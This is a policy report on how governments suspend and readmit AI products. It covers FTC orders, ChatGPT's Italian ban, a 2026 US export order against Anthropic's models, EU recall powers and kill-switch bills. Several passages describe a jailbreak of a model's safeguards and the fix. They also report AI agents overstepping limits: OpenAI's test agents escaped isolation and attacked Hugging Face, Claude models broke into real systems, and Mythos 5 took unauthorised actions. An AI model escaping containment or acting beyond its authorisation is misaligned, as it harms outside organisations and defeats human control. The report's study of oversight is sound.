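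DiResta found that the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about them. In one case, a media company and two marketing firms sold an advertising service called "Active Listening", which they claimed used AI to target people based on conversations picked up by their devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists resold at a large markup. The media company agreed to pay $880,000 and the marketing firms $25,000 each.

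Some of the newer orders also contain bans. FBA Machine allegedly took more than $15 million from customers by guaranteeing them an income from online shops run with AI software. The proposed settlement permanently bars the company and its owner from selling business opportunities.

The table compares the terms of five FTC orders.

| Company | Restriction | Length | What would let it resume |
|---|---|---|---|
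| Rite Aid | No facial recognition for security in its stores | Five years | The end of the ban, then a monitoring programme and evidence of accuracy |
| Rytr | No review-writing service | 20 years, cancelled after one | Nothing in the order |
| X-Mode | Must destroy its location data and products made from it | Immediate | It may keep them with people's consent or if it makes the data anonymous |
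| FBA Machine | No selling of business opportunities | Permanent | Nothing |
| Workado | No false or unsupported claims about its products | Not a ban on its product | Evidence for each claim |

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and presented it as accurate for general use, but the FTC alleged that the company had trained it mainly to classify academic writing. A regulator can check compliance with an order about advertising claims fairly easily by asking for the evidence behind them. It would be much harder to check whether thousands of shop employees are suspicious enough of facial recognition alerts.

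In its proposed policy statement of July 2026, the FTC continues this focus on deception. It warns AI companies against distorting their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed aims. Companies can avoid this deception by telling users clearly what the system prioritizes. Wrong answers alone do not break the law. A retailer that told shoppers the truth about a carelessly run facial recognition system would therefore not break this rule, even though the system might harm them as much as Rite Aid's did.

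### How often regulators stop an AI system

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm*, examined 1,060 incidents added before December 2024 to a public database of harms involving AI and algorithms. They used a language model to identify how each incident was responded to and by whom. The most common response was a public statement by whoever was responsible, in 51 per cent of cases. The table shows some of the more substantial responses. Numbers marked "about" are calculated from the study's percentages. A single incident can involve more than one group.

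| Response | All incidents | Involving regulators or other government bodies | Involving AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 357 | 220 | 72 |
| Penalty, such as a fine, prosecution or ban | 114 | 101 | About 12 |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 20 | 97 |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | About 8 | 109 |
| Shutdown of a product or feature | 47 | About 6 | 39 |

Regulators imposed most of the penalties, but companies made nearly all the changes to the systems. The study does not count bans separately, so temporary bans with conditions must be among the 101 penalties that regulators imposed. Rite Aid's ban is one of these penalties. Another is a fine on the Swedish police for using Clearview AI's facial recognition without proper authorisation.

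These counts are approximate. On a sample of 200 incidents, the model agreed with human coders 87 per cent of the time about what had happened and 79 per cent about who had done it. Such errors matter most for rare events. If the model wrongly reported a penalty in just 3 per cent of the incidents without one, it would add nearly 30 false penalties to the total. The database also relies largely on news reports, so it misses regulators' quieter interventions and probably overrepresents famous cases.

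*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to get rid of harmful algorithms. Organisations had dropped 24 of the algorithms in at least one place, usually by their own choice. Legal action took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care. Independent audits that measured an algorithm's errors were especially effective in persuading organisations to drop it. The researchers chose the cases partly because good public records existed, so 24 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often such campaigns succeed.

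The study lists Rite Aid's system among those that a government body had banned. But according to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid stopped using it in 2020, three years before the settlement, so the ban is not evidence that regulators stop harmful AI.

An algorithm sometimes stayed in use after one customer dropped it. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicted where crime would occur, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, later bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and still maintains versions of the software. Something similar could have happened with Rite Aid, because the FTC's order did not stop the chain's two vendors from selling facial recognition to other retailers.

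The orders so far show only that a regulator can bar a company from one use of AI and set detailed conditions for resuming it. No company has yet resumed a banned use under such an FTC order. The first good evidence on whether these bans reform companies could come from a retailer that resumes facial recognition after a ban and has to record its false matches, provided that the regulator reads the records.

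## AI services suspended and allowed back

No company has yet resumed a banned use of AI under an FTC order, but some AI developers have taken a service offline under government pressure and later brought it back. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for four weeks in 2023. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models worldwide after a US security order, and by 1 July it had restored both to at least some users. Within weeks, both companies made specific changes that officials wanted. It is much harder to tell whether either became more careful in the long term.

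The table also includes three other European cases, two of which have not ended in a return.

| Service or activity | What stopped | What officials wanted | Time out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The service in Italy | Clearer privacy information, rights over personal data, a legal basis for training | Four weeks | Return with the changes, then a fine that a court annulled |
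| Meta's AI training, 2024 | Plans to train on Europeans' public posts | Compliance with EU privacy law | Nearly a year | Training began on much stricter terms |
| Training of the chatbot Grok, 2024 | Use of Europeans' public posts on X | An end to the practice | Permanent | No return |
| DeepSeek in Italy | The Chinese company's AI service | Compliance with EU privacy law | Still banned in March 2026 | No return |
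| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | All access worldwide | Lower risk of misuse by foreign powers | Two weeks | Return to vetted US organisations first |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | All access worldwide | The same, including a fix for a way round its safeguards | 19 days | Return worldwide with a new safeguard |

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, according to a judgment by Rome's civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Decoder (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT in Italy.

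On 11 April, the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet demands on transparency, people's rights over their data, and the legal basis for training its models with that data, according to Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023). The service came back on 28 April, two days before the deadline. A spokesman said OpenAI had "met or clarified" the regulator's concerns, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023), which suggests that it answered some of them with explanations. The Garante's reasons for lifting the ban included the extra information OpenAI gave to users and non-users across Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

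Within weeks, OpenAI had also let people opt out of having their data used for training and added an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Regulators in Spain, France, Poland and Germany also opened inquiries that spring, so Italy was not the only source of pressure. But the changes closely matched the Garante's demands and came before its deadline, so the ban very probably caused most of them. Few of the older cases have such clear evidence of what caused the changes.

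The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT's return, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Most of the violations it cited dated from ChatGPT's launch, such as the lack of a legal basis for training and of any way to check users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had not run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May 2023, as the Garante had ordered in its terms for the return. OpenAI contested this. If the Garante was right, OpenAI met the conditions it had to satisfy before returning to Italy, but not the one due 17 days afterward. ZTE's agreement with the US government had the same weakness on a much larger scale.

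The Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU normally answers to the regulator of the country where that base is. The Irish regulator had confirmed in February 2024 that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary was such a base, and the judge held that the Garante should then have handed its case to Ireland. According to PPC Land, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied.

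The Garante told the court that it had already sent Ireland its files on violations it considered continuous. Those files are the most likely to contain evidence of how OpenAI behaved after its return. The Cross-Border Data Forum noted that by March 2026 no other European regulator had published a final decision on the period of ChatGPT's launch. A company can change its supervisor by moving its legal base to another country, and the regulator that set the conditions may then lose the power to enforce them.

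### Meta, X and DeepSeek

The Irish regulator has got a company to change its plans without a ban. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pause its plan to train AI models on public posts by European adults. During the pause, the regulator asked the board of European privacy regulators for a formal opinion on AI training, and the board adopted one that December. Meta started training in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way for people to object, and technical measures to strip out identifying details and filter the models' outputs. The Cross-Border Data Forum says these conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal.

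The long pause gave officials time to work out what they wanted, which the Garante had to do in 12 days. The pause was also easier to sustain because Meta had not yet started, so nobody lost a service they relied on and there was little public pressure to end it early.

The other two cases did not end in reform. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case closed the next month. DeepSeek did not engage with the Garante over the GDPR, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, and remained banned in Italy. Companies that refuse to deal with a regulator stay banned, so the record of those that return may have the same selection effect as the World Bank's release figures.

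### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one model, which the company says can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check users' requests and pass those that touch on areas such as cyberattacks or biology to a weaker model.

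Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, called US officials on 11 June with a report by its researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, wherever they lived. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it shut down both models for everyone.

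This was a security restriction under export control law, and the government did not find that Anthropic had misused AI. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Rite Aid's case, by contrast, the FTC alleged that the company had already harmed shoppers. Anthropic's case is still the closest test so far of letting a developer of advanced AI return after a suspension, because the company lost its most capable products and had to satisfy officials to get them back.

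### What the two sides disputed

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the government had acted reluctantly. By his account, a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026) reported this account and senior officials' claim that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

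People close to Anthropic gave a different account of the same day. They said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection, and one told Reuters that the government had approved it. By their account, officials then called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. In both accounts, officials asked for a withdrawal before they ordered one, but the accounts differ on how much Anthropic knew when it declined.

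In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also disputed the substance of the directive. It described the jailbreak as narrow and said the method had turned up a few minor weaknesses that other public models could find too. Government testers and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company said that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

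Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions because they worried that defenders would lose a tool they needed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

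An official responded to part of this argument, telling Axios that other models did not worry the government because they had not reached the level of Mythos. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced and found nothing new, while officials may have been asking what a jailbreak of such a capable model could produce next and what a foreign intelligence service might do with it. Moussouris's reading supports Anthropic on the first question. The second is harder for outsiders to judge because, as *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out, the government disclosed no specific security finding.

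The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the technical assessment was a job for another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, did not have to approve the order.

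### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. The company trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In Anthropic's own tests of the original jailbreak, reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same weaknesses as Fable. The company also disclosed that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a weakness, which its statement of 12 June had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

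A 99 per cent block is not the same as a closed door. If attempts succeeded independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The real risk is probably much lower. An account that triggers dozens of blocks is easy to notice, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work, the order made Fable less useful without making it much safer.

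Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic release it to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Officials could accept weaker safeguards because they knew who the users were. The release also gave the tool back to some of the defenders on whose behalf the security leaders had protested. The Federal Reserve similarly let Wells Fargo make emergency loans outside its cap. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

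Nobody had published the conditions for release in advance. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria would govern a return and who would decide (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Even after the partial clearance, it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government, according to Wingrove and Metz (*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

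The eventual reason for lifting the controls did not quite match the remedy either. Lutnick withdrew them after the bureau evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But a classifier treats all users alike, so it limits what a foreign intelligence officer can get from Fable without making it harder for that officer to log in. Officials may have thought this was enough, or they may have relied on measures that neither side disclosed.

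Perez nevertheless sees the return as something of a model, because officials reopened access in stages and tied it to evidence, an approach that existing AI rules almost entirely neglect. Of the 40 laws and other governance instruments he surveyed in the United States, Europe and Asia, only seven contained binding requirements on stopping an AI system, and none fully explained when it could resume.

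### After the return

In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. This resembles ZTE's suspended ban, but without an outside coordinator to check compliance. Compliance with a promise to deal with risks is also hard to measure, so a breach would be difficult to prove.

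Anthropic's own list of commitments is more concrete. The company promised to let officials test new models and their safeguards before release if the models advanced the frontier in areas that matter for national security. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks and to give the government computing power and staff for joint research. It began following outside reports more closely, with a team to monitor the main channels around the clock and a public programme where researchers can submit jailbreaks.

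The company also worked with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw before its discovery in 2021 would have scored high, but one that let a model find it today would score 0.

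An agreed scale would have helped both sides in June, when they disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. But Anthropic's version settles the main argument in the company's favour, because by its own account Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. A jailbreak's rating on this scale also falls as rival models improve. If a regulator tied a ban to it, a company could regain access by waiting for competitors to catch up, without fixing anything.

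On 7 August Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards on biology, which had been blocking many ordinary health questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests the change cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. This was not a relapse, since the June dispute concerned cybersecurity, and the change may well have been an improvement. But it shows how much a developer can alter a safeguard within weeks of a model's release, so an official who tests a model only on the day it returns knows little about how it will behave months later.

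On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises, because a contractor's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. Days later, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had turned off the cyber safeguards in all of these exercises, so the new classifier could not have prevented the incidents. The June talks had centred on what outsiders could get Fable to do, whereas these incidents came from what the models did under test. Conditions written in response to one failure tend to miss failures of a different kind. Similarly, ZTE's agreement covered export violations but not bribery.

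### Fast fixes and lasting change

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their products in weeks, while Wells Fargo needed more than seven years to get its asset cap lifted. Much of the difference comes from what officials asked for. Anyone can check whether a website has a privacy notice, and a tester can run Amazon's technique against a new classifier in an afternoon. The Federal Reserve wanted better risk management across a whole bank, which took years to build and verify.

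Delay also cost Wells Fargo little at first under its cap, whereas a withdrawn AI model earns nothing from the first day. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Bove noted that open hostility from the government could hinder the sale. A company in that position will accept almost any fix that takes engineers a couple of weeks. Its readiness to do so is weak evidence of how it would respond to a demand that took two years or required it to give up a profitable product.

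Pressure can also spread to companies that have received no order. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners approved by the government, then released it more widely in July. Altman called the process less than optimal. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share their models voluntarily. Ayres and Braithwaite expected the most severe penalties in their pyramid to have this effect.

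Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might instead make AI companies less willing to be frank with the government about their models. Anthropic has promised more access since June, which is evidence against this, but it did so under threat of a new ban. Companies that have not yet had a dispute with the government may decide to tell officials less, and this would be hard to detect because they would leave no record of what they held back.

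None of these cases has a comparison group. Anthropic had said at Fable's launch that people would find jailbreaks and that it would respond to them, so it might have fixed this one without a suspension. It might also have decided that the behaviour was harmless and left it alone. There are too few suspensions to resolve such doubts by averaging across cases. Perez used two language models to sort reports of some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. He kept 1,213, and in about 80 per cent of those nobody had stopped the system.

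Fable has also been back for only five months, which may be too short to show whether any reform will last. In Pittsburgh, the police reforms still looked sound a year after supervision ended. ChatGPT has been back much longer, but the Garante's case moved to Ireland before anyone had ruled on OpenAI's conduct after April 2023.

The classifier that Anthropic trained in June is weak evidence of lasting change, because the company could not have sold Fable without satisfying the government. Its response to later jailbreaks would be better evidence, since most of them will come when no official is holding back a product. The public reporting programme should show when researchers submit each jailbreak and when the company blocks it. If the time between the two stays short for several years, including for flaws that never reach the news, that would suggest the company's habits had changed as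 well as its product.

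## Legal powers to ban and readmit a developer of advanced AI

The US government used export control law to suspend Anthropic's models in June 2026. Congress has never passed a law that lets officials halt an AI model simply because it is dangerous. The European Commission has had such a power since August 2026 but has not yet used it. Neither American nor EU law specifies what a developer must do to return after a ban, so officials would have to set the terms case by case.

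| Legal route | Who can use it | What it can stop | Leading example and terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Sale of a model in the EU | No example yet |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Access by foreigners, which for Anthropic meant access by everyone | Anthropic, June 2026: a new safeguard and promises agreed in talks |
| Supply chain designation | Defense Department | Use of a company's products in the department's work | Anthropic, since February 2026: no return by late September |
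| Consumer protection order | Federal Trade Commission | A particular use or product | Rite Aid, 2024: five years, then a monitoring programme |
| Criminal settlement | Federal prosecutors | Whatever the company agrees to give up | KPMG, 2005: closed its private tax practice for good |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | State officials | Nothing | Civil penalties only |

### The European Commission

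The EU's AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and stricter rules for developers of the most advanced of these models. Developers have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, test a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

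The Act calls this a request, but Perez points out that it is binding, because a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales, which a developer with a fifth of its sales in the EU would make there in about 55 days. A developer could therefore profit from defying a recall, unless the Commission fined it again or found another way to stop it.

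Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to require safety measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A recall is the harshest measure but has the vaguest test, since it need only be "necessary and appropriate", although the EU's general requirement of proportionality would still apply.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act does not describe how a developer that has withdrawn its model could get permission to sell it again. The closest it comes is a process that could let a developer avoid a recall. The AI Office can open a formal dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer changes to end an investigation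 without a finding that they broke the law.

The Commission prefers to start with informal talks, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Mätzler dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but Mills (2026) dates them to 1 September in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* and reports that more than 30 companies received one.

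By then the Commission had a serious case to consider. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but Perez says they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack but did not know who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own.

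A Commission spokesman, asked about such incidents on 11 September, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office could open its first formal cases that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

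Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The models escaped during tests, while the power in Article 93 concerns whether a model is on the market. A recall would take a model away from customers without stopping the developer from running it in its own laboratory. The Act requires a stop button on high-risk AI systems, but Perez found that no public authority has the power to press it.

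### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, and the states can seek civil penalties from those that do not. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, but both states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The current version of New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

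Neither law lets officials interrupt a model, and Perez notes that neither tells the office that receives a report what to do with it. A report could still help another authority that can impose a ban. The public would learn little from the reports, because both states exempt them from public records laws.

The closest thing to a ban in California law concerns a much smaller offence. If a customer alters an AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the developer must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours. The customer must then stop using the system, but everyone else can continue to use it.

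### Federal powers in the United States

Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed a week before the June order against Anthropic, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme with developers. Developers could give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer does not limit existing powers, so the Commerce Department was still able to use its export powers a week later.

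On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord that recommends internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Perez, the accord does not mention halting an AI system.

Prosecutors could get further through a settlement, because a company facing charges may agree to give up a line of business. The executive order also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But prosecutors need a crime to charge, and under the December 2026 guidance on compliance programmes, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. A developer whose agents escaped by accident might therefore never face the threat of charges that leads companies to settle. The Federal Trade Commission can ban a product, as it did with Rytr's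 review-writing service, but it has recently focused on deception, so it is unlikely to issue an order against a developer that was honest about a dangerous model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has excluded Anthropic, a leading AI developer, from some of its work after a dispute that had little to do with failed safeguards. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company sought assurances that its technology would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, and the talks failed.

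In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Huamani reports that the designation lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's Claude models from its systems and bar their use in its work, including work by contractors (*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

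The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two legal provisions, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

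The September ruling let the exclusion continue even though the California judge had found the parallel designation illegal. A government with two legal bases for a ban needs to win on only one. The appeals court also accepted fear of what the company might do as grounds for excluding it, whereas debarment from federal contracts usually follows misconduct.

The most obvious way for Anthropic to be readmitted would have been to drop its limits on weapons and surveillance. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department wanted the company to tighten its safeguards. Conditions for readmission can make a company more or less careful, depending on what the official wants.

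### Perez's survey of forty laws and codes

The 40 instruments in Perez's survey include laws, international codes, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Seven have binding requirements on stopping AI: the EU AI Act, California's labelling law, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Three of the seven (the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law) cover stopping a system while it is running.

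Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities in the most detail. After a serious incident, the developer must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation, which implies that correcting the violation could allow the service to resume. None of the 40 specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they would need.

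In Perez's incident data, nobody stopped the harmful AI system in 972 incidents. A stop was possible in principle in 632 of these, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. This split depends partly on a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps.

The pattern reversed for AI that acts with little supervision, where technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about the agents that companies such as OpenAI build. Still, a ban on an agent may need cooperation from several companies. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent, including the model, the server that runs the agent's program and the power supply. Stopping the model from producing new instructions does not cancel those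 it has already sent.

### Bills before Congress

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security power to order a slowdown or shutdown. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. The bill had gone to a House subcommittee by the time of Perez's survey.

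The Secretary could act if an AI system's unintended behaviour killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage. Other triggers are interference with a shutdown order, concealment from a monitoring system and "a loss-of-control scenario". The last covers an AI system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which a hostile official could stretch to include many ordinary malfunctions.

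The bill is narrow in other respects. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face did not count, while officials could reply that the agents had left the test. The trigger based on deaths and damage also covers only conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, so it might not apply to a company that deliberately used its AI to harm people.

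A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to the appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual sales would reach the equivalent of the EU's 3 per cent maximum in 75 days:

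0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion = 75 × $20 million

The bill sets no time limit on a shutdown and no conditions for resuming. It does require the company to preserve the model and its operating records, which would let officials investigate the failure and test a repair.

On 24 September Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a separate bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

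### Permission that has to be renewed

Another approach would require developers to get permission to operate, which an official could then suspend. Perez cites a 2026 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield that includes suspending registration with no time limit. Other researchers have proposed building the permission into the processors that run advanced AI, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renewed their authorisation. This would make release fully conditional, because the developer would have to earn each renewal. Perez points out that its value depends on who decides and on what evidence.

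Perez proposes emergency orders that could also bind the companies supplying an agent's computing power and online tools. Each order would state its reasons and the conditions for resuming, name who may certify that the developer has met those conditions, and expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary.

### The case against a power to ban

The Pentagon dispute is good evidence that officials can use exclusion to punish a company they disagree with. A general shutdown would be a harsher punishment than the supply chain designation, because Anthropic would lose every customer, not just military work. The AI Kill Switch Act limits orders to listed incidents and requires a report to Congress, so *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) overstates the case in objecting that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". But the same official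 would decide whether an incident had occurred and how to respond.

Courts can be a slow remedy. The California court granted a preliminary injunction about a month after the designation, but the Washington appeals court refused interim relief in April. The rulings on whether the designations were legal took about six and seven months, and in that time a suspended model could lose most of its value to newer ones. A company under a worldwide ban might accept unjustified conditions because it could not afford to wait for a judge, and its agreement would then look like reform in the government's records.

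Few companies sell the most advanced models, so a long suspension of one would also leave customers with less choice and give its competitors more power over prices. Competitors would therefore have a reason to report one another's faults. Some reports would reveal real dangers, but officials would need the skill to recognise exaggerated ones.

These objections apply less to a carefully limited law than to having no dedicated law, since the US government has already suspended or excluded Anthropic twice without a law written for AI. A dedicated law could require the government to publish its grounds for a ban, a judge to review the ban quickly, and a named official to decide whether to lift it. It would restrain the government only if it also limited older powers such as export controls, which officials could otherwise use to avoid the new procedures.

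Perez's automatic expiry would protect a company from a ban that officials could no longer justify, but the government would have to keep justifying the ban to maintain it. A company might then wait for officials to lose interest or for a new administration to take office. Under the World Bank's system, by contrast, a barred company stays out until it proves that it has changed.

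## Designing a conditional ban for a developer of advanced AI

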